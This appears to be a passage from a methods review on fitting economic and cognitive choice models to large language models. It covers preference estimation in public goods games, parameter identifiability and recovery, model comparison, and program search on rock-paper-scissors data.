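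A low contribution in a longer game has even more possible causes. For example, in a two-round public goods game, each contributed token might return 0.6 tokens to the contributor and give 0.8 to the partner. In round 2, the partner contributes whatever the player contributed in round 1. Contributing all 10 tokens in round 1 therefore costs the player 4 tokens in that round and earns 8 in the next.

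| Player | Contribution in round 1 | Contribution in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | 10 | 0 |
| Selfish, considers only the current round | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish, counts later tokens at 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish, doesn't believe the partner will copy | 0 | 0 |
| Puts 40% of the weight on the partner's payoff, plans ahead | 10 | 10 |

Three of these players produce the same record for different reasons, and a random error or a tendency to repeat an earlier choice could also produce it. Changing the payoffs helps narrow down the explanation. If the two returns are 0.8 and 0.9, contributing loses 2 tokens now and gains 9 later, which the player who discounts the future values at 3.6. That player now contributes in round 1, and the other two still don't. To tell those two apart, the researcher must find out what the player expects the partner to do.

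### The Preference-Behavior Model

In October 2026, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, introduced a fitted model that estimates preferences together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making. Its utility function is

$$U = \frac{1}{10}\Bigl\{\theta_m\bigl[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_a Y\bigr]-\theta_{eq}\,|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E\Bigr\},$$

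where $X$ is the player's total payoff, $Y$ the partner's, and $E$ an environmental outcome that never counts as money. Altruism, $\theta_a$, is the share of the money weight $\theta_m$ that goes to the partner's payoff. A positive $\theta_{eq}$ means that the player dislikes inequality, and a negative one means that it seeks inequality. The sizes of $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ must add up to 1. Without this constraint, doubling all the weights and halving the choice precision would leave every prediction unchanged.

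Five more parameters describe how the player turns these values into choices.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value for a perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| Choice precision, $\beta$ | How strictly choices follow values | Very high |
| Discount factor, $\delta$ | Weight on gains in later rounds | 1 |
| One-step planning, $\omega$ | Probability of considering only the current round | 0 |
| Repetition bias, $b$ | Bonus for the previous action | 0 |
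| Lapse rate, $\epsilon$ | Probability of choosing at random | 0 |

For each possible action, the fitted model calculates one value that includes the later rounds and another that covers only the current round. The softmax choice rule, with the repetition bonus added, turns each set of values into probabilities, $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{one}}$. With 11 possible actions, the final probability of action $a$ is

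$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\bigl[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\bigr]+\frac{\epsilon}{11}.$$

Suppose a contribution of 10 has a probability of 0.8 with full planning and 0.1 with one-step planning. With $\omega = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.11$, its overall probability is 0.89 × (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1) + 0.01 = 0.57.

Abels and colleagues estimate all the parameters together with Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each combination of parameter values is before seeing the data, and weight it by the likelihood of the observed choices. They then draw many combinations from the resulting distribution. If low altruism with long planning explains the choices as well as high altruism with short planning, the draws include both, and the interval for altruism widens. The prior is uniform over mixtures of the three weights but favours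 nearly optimal decision-making.

### Three games with a known partner

Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in a public goods game, a collective-risk dilemma and a common-pool game, in which two players draw on a shared resource that can collapse. Each model played one to five rounds with a scripted partner, and both players received 10 tokens per round. The prompt included the partner's rule, such as always contributing 5 or copying the other player's last move. The fitted model used the same rule to calculate the value of each action, so in principle a wrong belief about the partner could not distort the estimates.

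For each game, a program generated 500 scenarios with different payoffs, lengths, partners and environmental effects. The language models played 100 of them ten times and the rest once. The repeats showed how much the choices varied, and the varied scenarios set motives against each other. In some public goods scenarios, for example, contributing helped the partner but harmed the environment.

The language models also completed 15 tests without a strategic partner, ten of them established in research on people and five new. In some, the model divided money with a passive recipient. In others, it chose between money for itself and a donation to an environmental cause. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to the answers but kept only the softmax rule and the lapse rate, since these tests have no later rounds.

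Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted the recipient's payoff about as heavily as their own in the tests, but their estimated altruism in the games was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in every game than in the tests, while the weight on inequality was near zero in both.

Poor planning can't explain this gap. Abels and colleagues used the parameters from the tests to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there is no future to plan for. In all three games, all three language models earned more for themselves than predicted. The predictions based on the tests therefore overestimated how much these models give up for a partner.

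The gap could still come from how the tasks were presented. A partner that follows a disclosed rule may look like a computer program, which gives a model less reason to care about its payoff. The environmental outcome was a donation or a retired emission permit in the tests but an abstract unit in the games. The study doesn't vary these features separately, so it can't show which one lowered the weights.

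### Personas as known targets

Nobody knows the true preferences of an uninstructed model, so Abels and colleagues also assigned preferences to the models. They wrote 24 persona descriptions with different mixtures of concern for money, the partner, equality and the environment. One described no concern for anything, and the other 23 each had a numerical target. The descriptions contained no numbers. If the estimated preferences match the targets, the model must have followed the description and the method must have detected the assigned preferences.

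Across all weights, the correlation between targets and estimates was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the tests. The average estimates matched the targets' broad priorities better than their exact balances.

| Weight | Target | Average estimate in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 / 1 | 0.05 / 0.93 |
| Inequality | −1 / −0.5 / 1 | −0.99 / −0.27 / 0.98 |
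| Money | 1/3 / 1/2 | 0.47 / 0.48 |

The average estimates barely differ between target money weights of one third and one half, although each average combines personas that also differ in other ways. High correlations can hide this problem, because most of the variation comes from the extreme targets.

The estimated weights also depend on the game. The persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.423 in the common-pool game. It may have acted differently in the common-pool game, or its choices there may have been less informative. Restraint in that game often raises the player's own earnings too, so it can be consistent with several motives.

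A missed target could therefore come from either the language model's behaviour or measurement error. A parameter-recovery test would help distinguish the two, but Abels and colleagues report none. They show that freely estimated preferences predicted new choices better than the targets did, even when the other parameters were fitted in both cases. At least some of the departures from the targets therefore reflect the models' behaviour.

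Other studies also find that persona instructions have uneven effects. Cook and colleagues collected about 25,000 dictator-game offers per model with 60 personas. The personas explained 65% of the variation in offers for Gemma 3, but at most 6% for the other six models. Those personas described people's jobs and backgrounds, whereas Abels and colleagues described the preferences directly, which probably made their instructions easier to follow.

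### Prediction and transfer

Abels and colleagues fitted the model's parameters to three quarters of the scenarios and used them to predict choices in the rest. They measured the predictions in six ways, including the probability given to the actual choice and the share of choices predicted correctly. In every game, the full model did significantly better on all six measures than a version with the target preferences and fitted decision parameters. It also did better than a version with fitted preferences and nearly perfect decisions.

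These comparisons support estimating preferences and imperfections together, but they don't show that every part of the model is needed. None of the reported alternatives combines fitted preferences with choice precision alone, so most of the gain over the perfect planner might come from allowing some noise, with little from discounting, one-step planning or repetition.

Parameters that Abels and colleagues fitted in one game also predicted choices in another without adjustment. The transferred model usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the benchmark, a nearly perfect planner with the target preferences. It was slightly less accurate in transfers to the common-pool game for Qwen and from the common-pool game to the public goods game for Muse. It always gave the observed choices a higher probability than the benchmark did, but this was an easy test because the benchmark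 gives almost no probability to any action except the one it ranks highest.

Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions of both other games, for all three models and on all six measures. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because the dilemma resembles both games. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a collective loss, as in the common-pool game. A researcher who can run only one game might therefore choose this one.

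The transfer moved preferences and decision parameters together, so its success doesn't prove that the preferences alone are stable. Comparing the weights directly gives better evidence of stability. Across personas, the weights from one game correlated with those from another about as strongly as the written targets did, and sometimes more strongly. For money and the environment, they also correlated more strongly than the weights from the 15 tests did.

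### Beliefs, wording and missing motives

Disclosing the partner's rule removes a major source of error only if the language model understands and believes it. A model that doubts its partner will copy a contribution behaves like the one-step planner in the two-round example, so a researcher fitting its choices would probably conclude that it doesn't plan far ahead. Asking the model in a separate session to predict the partner's next move would detect this doubt. If the partner's rule is unknown or changes over time, the researcher would also have to estimate the model's beliefs, and could easily mistake wrong beliefs for selfishness.

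Each game and each persona had only one wording. Since wording strongly affects choices in other studies, the weights may partly reflect these particular prompts. The utility function combines altruism with a dislike of inequality, so it can represent a player whose guilt is stronger than its envy, the pattern reported for Gemma-7B. But because altruism can't be negative, it can't represent a player whose envy is stronger, which is the usual order in people. For such a player, the altruism estimate would probably be near zero, its lower limit.

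A fit can show signs of such problems. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) fitted a different model of concern for others to 800 persona-based agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. The estimated weight on the partner was zero or negative for 41.8% of the agents, compared with 22.3% of people. But another parameter reached its upper limit for 29.1% of the agents, compared with 4.7% of people. When a parameter hits its limit, the others may shift to compensate, so part of the apparent selfishness could come from an equation that doesn't suit these agents.

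## Checking the fitted model and searching for a better one

A parameter estimate at the limit of its allowed range is an obvious sign that a fitted model may be wrong. Most problems are harder to see, so researchers run five checks. The first two test whether the choices can determine the parameters and whether the fitting method recovers parameter values the researcher already knows. The other three test whether the equation performs better than alternative equations, predicts new choices, and generates simulated choices that resemble the real ones.

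### Parameters that the choices can't determine

A fitted model is identifiable if different parameter values always predict different choice probabilities, according to the definition that Broomell, Sloman and He (2026) use in *Toward Generalizable Estimation of Behavioral Models with Parameter Dependencies*. Prospect theory fails this condition when every lottery contains only losses. The loss-aversion parameter $\lambda$ then multiplies the value of every option, so the softmax choice rule depends on

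$$\beta\,(V_1 - V_2) = (\beta\lambda)\,(v_1 - v_2) ,$$

where $V$ is an option's value and $v$ is what its value would be without loss aversion. Only the product of choice precision and loss aversion affects the choices.

In the earlier choice between a sure loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100, a curvature of 0.88 makes the gamble better by $2.50\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is loss aversion. A loss aversion of 2.25 with a precision of 0.1 predicts that the chooser gambles with probability 0.64. A loss aversion of 1 with a precision of 0.225 gives exactly the same prediction, as does a loss aversion of 4.5 with a precision of 0.05. Adding more lotteries that involve only losses doesn't help, because their choice probabilities depend on loss aversion and precision only through the product of the two.

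Estimating loss aversion requires mixed lotteries, which can result in either a gain or a loss. If the data combine lotteries over losses with separate lotteries over gains, the gain lotteries determine $\beta$ and the researcher can divide it out. But the resulting $\lambda$ only measures how much more consistently the chooser picks the higher-valued lottery when choosing between losses than between gains. A fit of this kind produced the implausible loss aversion of 66 for people in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*.

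Even an identifiable model can give misleading estimates. Broomell and colleagues simulated a model of lottery choice with only two parameters, curvature and choice precision. When the true curvature was 0.3, the average estimate was 0.30 for a precise chooser but 0.59 for a noisy one. They also found that an experiment with 138 lottery choices per person had a 46% chance of distinguishing typical prospect-theory parameters from expected utility for a single person. When they redrew the same number of lotteries from the same set, the chance ranged from 29% to 61%. A researcher can reduce the noise by asking a language model the same questions thousands of times, but needs different questions to separate parameters that those questions confound.

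### Recovering known parameters

Parameter recovery tests the whole procedure on artificial data. Following *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019), the researcher picks parameter values, simulates choices in the planned experiment, fits the model to those choices, and compares the estimates with the original values. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* calls a correlation between the two poor below 0.4, fair up to 0.6, good up to 0.75 and excellent above that. The correlation would be perfect even if every recovered learning rate were twice the true one, so Wilson and Collins recommend plotting the estimates against the original values. They also recommend checking whether the recovered parameters correlate with each other when the original values did not, which would mean that the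 fit can offset a change in one parameter by changing another.

The simulated values should cover the range found in the real data. In Wilson and Collins's example, a bandit task with 1,000 trials, choice precision was recoverable between about 1 and 10 but less so outside that range. This matters because many language models choose almost deterministically. If two options differ in value by 0.5, a language model with a precision of 20 picks the better one 99.995% of the time, and one with a precision of 40 picks it even more often. No realistic number of answers could distinguish these two precisions, so the researcher should report only a lower limit on precision.

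Leaving a habit out of the fitted equation can distort the estimates of the parameters of interest. Wilson and Collins simulated players who favoured the option on one side, and they recovered both learning rate and precision much better when the equation included this bias. For the same reason, the equation for a language model that favours the first option should include that bias.

Loss aversion is especially hard to recover. *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains* reports that in tasks where people accept or reject gambles, estimates of loss aversion are highly correlated with estimates of a general tendency to accept or reject. Yechiam and Tarabeih used such a task to estimate loss aversion in language models, so a model that tends to decline any offer would look loss-averse.

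Even successful recovery, such as the one in the 2025 exploration study, leaves open whether the equation is right.

### Comparing rival equations

An equation with extra parameters can almost always match the observed choices more closely, because it can also fit accidents in the data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty for each parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln L + k \ln n$$

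Here $\ln L$ is the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameters, $k$ is the number of parameters, and $n$ is the number of choices. Lower scores are better. The table compares two models of the same 200 choices, so each parameter adds a penalty of 5.3.

| | Log-likelihood | −2 × log-likelihood | Penalty | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | −110 | 220 | 5.3 | 225.3 |
| Three parameters | −106 | 212 | 15.9 | 227.9 |

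The simpler model is the better choice because the two extra parameters in the larger model raise the log-likelihood by only 4, less than the 5.3 needed to justify including them.

The margin is small, and the Akaike information criterion reverses the result. It adds 2 per parameter regardless of the number of choices, which gives 222 for the simpler model and 218 for the other. Wilson and Collins recommend model recovery to find out which criterion suits an experiment. The researcher simulates data from each candidate model, fits all the candidates to each data set, and counts how often each criterion selects the model that generated the data.

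In their example with five models of a bandit task and noisy players, BIC picked the most complex model for only 30% of the data sets that this model had generated. But when the most complex model won, it had generated the data 97% of the time. The simplest model, random responding, had generated the data in only 54% of its wins. A win for a simple model may therefore mean only that the data were too noisy to support a better one.

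Language models create the opposite problem, because it is easy to collect many answers from them. With 2,000 answers instead of 200 and the same average fit per answer, the log-likelihoods in the table would be −1,100 and −1,060. The BIC scores would be 2,207.6 and 2,142.8, clearly favouring the three-parameter model. With enough answers, even a tiny improvement in average fit outweighs the penalty for extra parameters. If the extra answers come from repeating the same questions, the improvement may also be specific to those questions.

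### Predicting choices outside the fit

To test a fitted model on held-out data, the researcher fits the parameters to one part of the data and calculates the likelihood of the rest. In cross-validation, the parts then swap roles. To compare data sets of different sizes, researchers often report the normalised likelihood, $e^{\ln L / n}$, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the fitted model gave to the $n$ actual choices. A log-likelihood of −110 over 200 choices gives 0.577, compared with 0.5 for random guessing between two options.

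The result depends on what the researcher holds out. If a model answered each question 20 times and the researcher holds out five of the answers to each, the test contains no new questions. Holding out whole questions tests whether the equation predicts choices at new payoffs, and holding out wordings, as Dong and colleagues did, tests whether it still predicts well when the prompt changes. In learning tasks and repeated games, it makes sense to hold out whole games, because the rounds within a game depend on each other.

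### Simulating from the fitted model

A model can fit better than all its rivals and still fail to reproduce the main feature of the behaviour. Wilson and Collins describe an example by Palminteri and colleagues, who simulated a reward-learning player in a task where the better option changes without notice. They fitted two models to the player's choices. One repeats earlier choices and ignores rewards, and the other is win-stay-lose-shift. The first fitted better because the player mostly repeated its earlier choices. But when the researchers simulated the task with the fitted models, the first did not learn to switch when the other option became better.

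Researchers should therefore run the fitted model through the experiment, with its own choices determining what happens next, and analyse the results like real data. A weaker check gives the model the real history before each choice and has it predict only that choice. This can hide a failure, because the real player's choices keep returning the model to situations it would not have reached on its own. A simulation should reproduce the effects the researcher cares about, such as a shift after a loss or a drop in cooperation in the final round. The equation for the two-planet bandit task would fail this check, since it predicts far more switching after losses than DeepSeek and Gemini showed.

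### How predictable the choices are

These comparisons only rank the equations against each other, so one will have the lowest BIC even if they all fit badly. This could happen with a language model, because economists and psychologists designed the standard equations around human habits, and the model may follow a rule that none of them contains.

The likelihood alone doesn't show whether the fitted equation can be improved, unless the researcher knows the highest likelihood any equation could be expected to reach. If a chooser picks A with a fixed probability of 0.8, even an equation that predicts this probability exactly has an expected normalised likelihood of only 0.61. For an open-weight language model that answers in one token, the researcher can read the answer probabilities and calculate this maximum.

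For other systems, researchers can estimate how predictable the choices are by training a neural network to predict the next choice from the history. In a game with three moves, for example, random guessing has a normalised likelihood of 0.33. If the best equation reaches 0.50 and a network reaches 0.60 on held-out games, the equation is missing a good deal of predictable behaviour. If the network does no better than the equation, the equation may still be missing something, because the network may have had too little data or may have overfitted. The network's score is only a lower bound on how predictable the choices are.

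A neural network can predict choices better than the fitted model without explaining what the model misses. Automated program search looks for readable equations that capture what is missing. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write and improve programs that predict choices. A year later, researchers applied the method to the behaviour of language models.

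### Rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models in games of 300 rounds. A win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability one third. A player who does this can't be exploited but also can't exploit an opponent.

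The opponents were 15 programmed bots. Seven followed a fixed rule in 90% of rounds, such as playing the move that beats their own last move. The other eight predicted the player's next move from patterns in the player's moves and always played to beat that prediction. A player could exploit any bot by working out its method.

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120B each played 20 games against every bot, for 90,000 choices per model. All four used their default reasoning level and a sampling temperature of 0.5.

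The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people and found the fixed bots' patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex fixed bot. Against the next two most complex, people and gpt-oss-120B were also near chance, while the other three models did better. The win rate of gpt-oss-120B fell as the games went on. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people won less often than random play would, while the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won slightly more often.

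These results differ from those for an earlier generation of models. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, play rock-paper-scissors against two rule-based bots. Against one bot, people finished 6.4 wins ahead on average, while the language models finished 6.4 wins behind. Zheng and colleagues compared win counts and the frequency of each kind of switch. These comparisons can show that players differ, but not which rule would reproduce their moves.

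### The rival models

Wang and colleagues compared their programs with three alternatives. The Nash equilibrium gives every move a probability of one third. A recurrent neural network, which reads the game one round at a time, served as the flexible black box. The third was an extension of experience-weighted attraction, a learning model that the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published in 1999. It gives each move $j$ a score, called its attraction:

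$$A_j(t) = \frac{\phi\,N(t-1)\,A_j(t-1) + \bigl[\delta + (1-\delta)\,\mathbb{1}_j(t)\bigr]\,\pi_j(t)}{N(t)}, \qquad N(t) = \rho\,N(t-1) + 1$$

Here $\pi_j(t)$ is the payoff that move $j$ earned or would have earned in round $t$, and $\mathbb{1}_j(t)$ is 1 for the move actually played and 0 for the others. $N$ measures accumulated experience, and $\phi$ and $\rho$ control how quickly old attractions and old experience fade. A softmax rule turns the attractions into choice probabilities.

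The parameter $\delta$ is the weight on payoffs from moves the player did not make. For example, a player who chooses rock against paper earns −1 but would have earned 3 with scissors. With $\delta = 0$, the player learns only from the −1, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, while with $\delta = 1$ the player also gives full weight to the 3 points scissors would have earned.

Wang and colleagues' version keeps separate attractions for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds, and can account for the opponent learning too. The separate attractions let it learn responses to specific sequences, but it may learn too slowly, because 300 rounds spread evenly over the histories would give each one fewer than four visits.

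### Searching for programs

The search used AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind. It starts from a short Python program that gives all moves equal probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposes changes, a fitting routine sets the new program's parameters (at most ten), and the system scores the result. High-scoring programs become the starting points for further changes. Google also develops Gemini and employed all four researchers at the time.

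The score has two parts, cross-validated likelihood and simplicity. Wang and colleagues measured simplicity with Halstead effort, a measure from software engineering that grows with the number and variety of operations and variables in the code. BIC would have given every program the same penalty, because they all had the same number of parameters and the same data.

The researchers ran the search on half of the games and evaluated the resulting programs on the other half. The programs predicted all five data sets significantly better than experience-weighted attraction did. They predicted people and gpt-oss-120B as well as the neural network did, and the other three models better. The network's accuracy was therefore not an upper limit in this study, perhaps because the network overfitted.

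Many programs predicted about equally well but differed greatly in complexity. The researchers therefore looked at the programs that no other program beat on both fit and simplicity. From those with a held-out normalised likelihood within 0.005 of the best, they picked the simplest. For example, if the best program scored 0.500, they would prefer a simpler one that scored 0.496 but not one that scored 0.494. The selected program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, compared with 0.333 for the Nash equilibrium.

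The evaluation games influenced both this selection and the choice of the best of three search runs, so the reported scores are probably slightly too high. A third set of games, used only once at the end, would have avoided this.

### Testing each program on other players

Wang and colleagues fitted each selected program to the other players' data to see whether players differed in structure or only in parameter values. If a program written for one player predicts another equally well once its parameters are refitted, the same structure can describe both.

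The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were largely interchangeable. On the Gemini 2.5 Pro data, a program for one of the other two models did as well as the best program. The gap was 0.005 on the Gemini 2.5 Flash data and 0.017 on the GPT 5.1 data. The second gap is small but more than three times the tolerance in the selection rule. The program for people predicted language models significantly worse than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people significantly worse than the program for people did. The program for gpt-oss-120B predicted the other players poorly.

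### Larger opponent models

All five selected programs have one part that learns the value of each move from past payoffs and another that tracks the opponent's moves to predict the next one. The table shows how much the second part records.

| Player | Numbers in the opponent model | What they record | Learns from moves not played |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | How often the opponent plays each move | No |
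| gpt-oss-120B | 3 | The same | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 9 | Which move follows each move | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 | Which move follows each pair of moves | Yes |

A bot that usually cycles from rock to paper to scissors plays each move about a third of the time, so counting its moves does not help predict the next one. A table with nine entries, one for each pair of consecutive moves, soon shows that paper usually follows rock. Wang and colleagues suggest that the frontier systems won more often because their opponent models were larger. None of the programs takes into account that the opponent may also be modelling the player. In level-k terms, they are all level-1 players, which fits their limited success against the adaptive bots.

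The size of the opponent model probably doesn't explain everything. The frontier models' clearest advantage was against two bots whose next move depends on their own last move and on whether they won, lost or tied. Gemini's nine numbers leave out the result of the round, so they can't fully capture this kind of rule. The value-learning part can, because in the Gemini and GPT 5.1 programs it stores a separate value for every combination of both players' last moves.

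The program for people has a value table of the same size, but two features could make it learn more slowly. It learns nothing from moves it did not play, and it looks up values using a running average of the opponent's moves instead of the last move. Removing one feature at a time from the Gemini program and running it against the bots would show which matters.

The comparison with people has other weaknesses. The language models received a written record of all earlier rounds before each choice, while people saw only the latest result and had to remember the rest. The programs for language models may therefore track longer sequences partly because the prompt listed them. Most people also played only one game, so the researchers fitted one set of parameters to everyone. If different people tracked different patterns, the best average description could be simpler than any individual's strategy.

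Wang and colleagues also tested whether the programs reproduce the players' win rates. They had each program choose a move in every round of the recorded games and scored it against the bot's recorded move. The win rates matched closely for the fixed bots and less closely for the adaptive bots and for gpt-oss-120B. This test is the weaker form of simulation, because the history always came from the real player. The stronger form, in which the fitted program plays complete games, would be easy to run because the bots are programs themselves.

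### Reading programs as mechanisms

Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses that predict behaviour well, and do not claim that the programs show how the players decide. The search selects programs by how well they predict, and a program can predict well even if the player decides in a different way. They add that the human program describes average play, that experts would probably track opponents in more sophisticated ways, and that the study covers only one game. They leave looking for matching computations inside the networks to future work.

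LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) also show how easily different programs can produce the same behaviour. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, they searched for programs that reproduce wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule for transforming coloured grids. They found programs for about half of the errors that people and language models made. For the human errors they could reproduce, they found a median of two different programs per error. Like Wang and colleagues, they caution that a program does not in itself describe the process that led to the answer.

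Program search also needs some checks that hand-written equations rarely do. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) reports that generated programs can read the choice they are supposed to predict, or outcomes that come after it. To catch this, the system alters the later data and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change. AlphaEvolve's template in the rock-paper-scissors study prevents the problem by passing the program one round at a time. Kwon, Seo and Lee's system also looks for parameters that are strongly correlated or hardly vary between people, and prompts a language model to simplify the equation. On human data from a two-step planning task, the programs it produced had an average BIC of about 221, compared with 255 for the better of two standard models.

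Researchers can run a recovery test on the search itself. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) first checked whether its system could find the strategy that produced simulated choices, including deliberately unusual strategies, before applying it to people. For rock-paper-scissors, a researcher could simulate players with opponent models of 3, 9 and 27 numbers and check whether AlphaEvolve returns the right size each time.

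The same system also designs experiments for which the competing theories predict different results. This is the best way to choose between programs that fit equally well. For example, a bot whose next move depends on its own last two moves would separate the program for GPT 5.1 from the Gemini programs, because only the GPT 5.1 program can represent that rule.

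## Deciding what the measured traits mean

The programs that AlphaEvolve found for rock-paper-scissors predict moves well, but this doesn't show that the players choose the way the programs do. The same gap exists for any fitted parameter. If a researcher reports that a language model has a loss aversion of 1.8, the report could make any of three claims:

- **Summary:** an equation with this value reproduces the model's choices in the experiment.
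- **Prediction:** the value also helps to predict the model's choices in other tasks.
- **Process:** something inside the network gives losses extra weight, and this produces the choices.

A summary needs consistent choices, recoverable parameters and a good fit. A prediction also needs data from a task not used in the fit. To support a claim about process, the researcher has to measure or change the network's internal activity, because many processes can lead to the same choices.

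### The dual-validity framework

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) sets out the theory behind the workflow described earlier. It combines psychometrics, which deals with what a score means, and causal inference, which deals with what a study can establish about cause and effect. Research on language models needs both because a model's answer is often both a measurement and the outcome of an experiment. For example, a comparison of risk aversion under two system prompts fails if the measure is unreliable or if the prompts also differ in some other way, such as length.

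Stronger claims need more evidence. To describe a model's behaviour, researchers need a reliable measure and grounds for the label they give the behaviour. If the model is to stand in for people, it must still match human data when the wording, task and population change. To use the model as a theory of human thought, researchers need evidence about its internal computations. A process claim is less ambitious because it concerns only how the network produces its answers, but it also needs evidence about that process. Lin adopts a strict standard from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a measure is valid only if the trait exists in the system and changes in the trait cause changes in the score.

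A measure's reliability limits how well it can predict anything else. Apart from sampling error, its correlation with another measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability. For the seven open-weight models that Buchanan and Foster tested in three wordings, the risk aversion estimates from the main wording correlate at 0.60 with those from neutral synonyms and at −0.13 with those from the compact table. If 0.60 is the reliability, the estimates could correlate at most at 0.77 with how these models invest elsewhere. If −0.13 is closer to the truth, they are useless for predicting which model will be more cautious. Seven models are too few to tell which figure is more typical.

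### Stated principles and concrete choices

The easiest way to predict a model's choices would be to ask about its principles. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tested how well a model's answers match its choices. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and paired each with several concrete scenarios involving the same two principles. The stated preference was the share of answers that favoured a principle across ten rewordings of the general question. The revealed preference was the share of scenarios in which the model's choice fitted that principle. A model that endorses a principle in 90% of its general answers and follows it in 50% of the scenarios has a deviation of 0.4.

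| Mean deviation | All questions | Risk | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 0.466 | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.355 | 0.260 | 0.288 |

Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because about 84% of its general answers were neutral. The model did take sides in the concrete scenarios, so its general answers would have been almost useless for predicting its choices there.

These deviations overstate the inconsistency. A model that picks each principle with probability one half in both settings is consistent, but chance alone would give it an average deviation of 0.22 with ten general answers and five scenarios. Some scenarios also pose a different question from the general one. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life for five and refused to sacrifice two for five, which isn't a contradiction. Another general question is about what people look for in a partner, while its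 scenarios are about whom the model would like if it were Peter or Kate.

The dating scenarios show why a model's explanation is weak evidence of how it made a choice. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner for Peter and the higher earner for Kate, although the descriptions differed only in gender. It justified its choice for Kate by citing compatibility and didn't mention gender.

Gu and colleagues infer that GPT-4.1's internal reasoning shifts more than Gemini's because its Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between stated and revealed preferences, is higher (0.697 against 0.424). The divergence doesn't support this inference, because they calculate both measures from the same answer shares and neither contains information about the network's internal activity. The divergence gives more weight to shifts that end near certainty, so a rise from 80% to 100% counts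 2.7 times as much as a rise from 50% to 70%.

Indirect measures may predict better than direct questions. Lin cites a study in which chatbots' answers to personality questionnaires correlated only weakly with how users perceived them. In another study, scores on a word-association test correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of the text the models generated.

### Tendency, competence and reliability

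*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measures tradeoffs through models' choices and reports three scores for each test. The litmus score measures how a model balances two conflicting goals, and the reliability score measures how consistent that balance is. The competency score measures how well the model pursues a single stated goal in the same setting.

In one test of patience, a model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. The litmus score is the annual interest rate that best matches the model's choices, and it ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To measure competency, the researchers state the user's interest rate in the prompt and count the correct choices.

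In a second test, a model assigns four tasks to four workers in each of 30 rounds. Workers earn more for larger tasks, and some workers are more productive than others. Giving the largest tasks to the most productive workers raises the company's revenue but makes pay unequal. The prompt gives efficiency and equality as goals without saying how to weigh them. A litmus score of 0 means full equality and 1 means full efficiency. The last row of the table is a rough calculation for a program that assigns tasks at random, based on the published settings.

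| | Litmus | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Random assignment | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

A litmus score means little without competence. Over 30 rounds, the random program gives everyone a similar share of large tasks, so it appears to favour equality reliably. The competency score shows otherwise, because the program still assigns tasks at random when revenue is the only goal, and earns only about 70% of the maximum. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly lower competency score than this program, so its litmus score of 0.33 might reflect a preference or a failed attempt at either goal.

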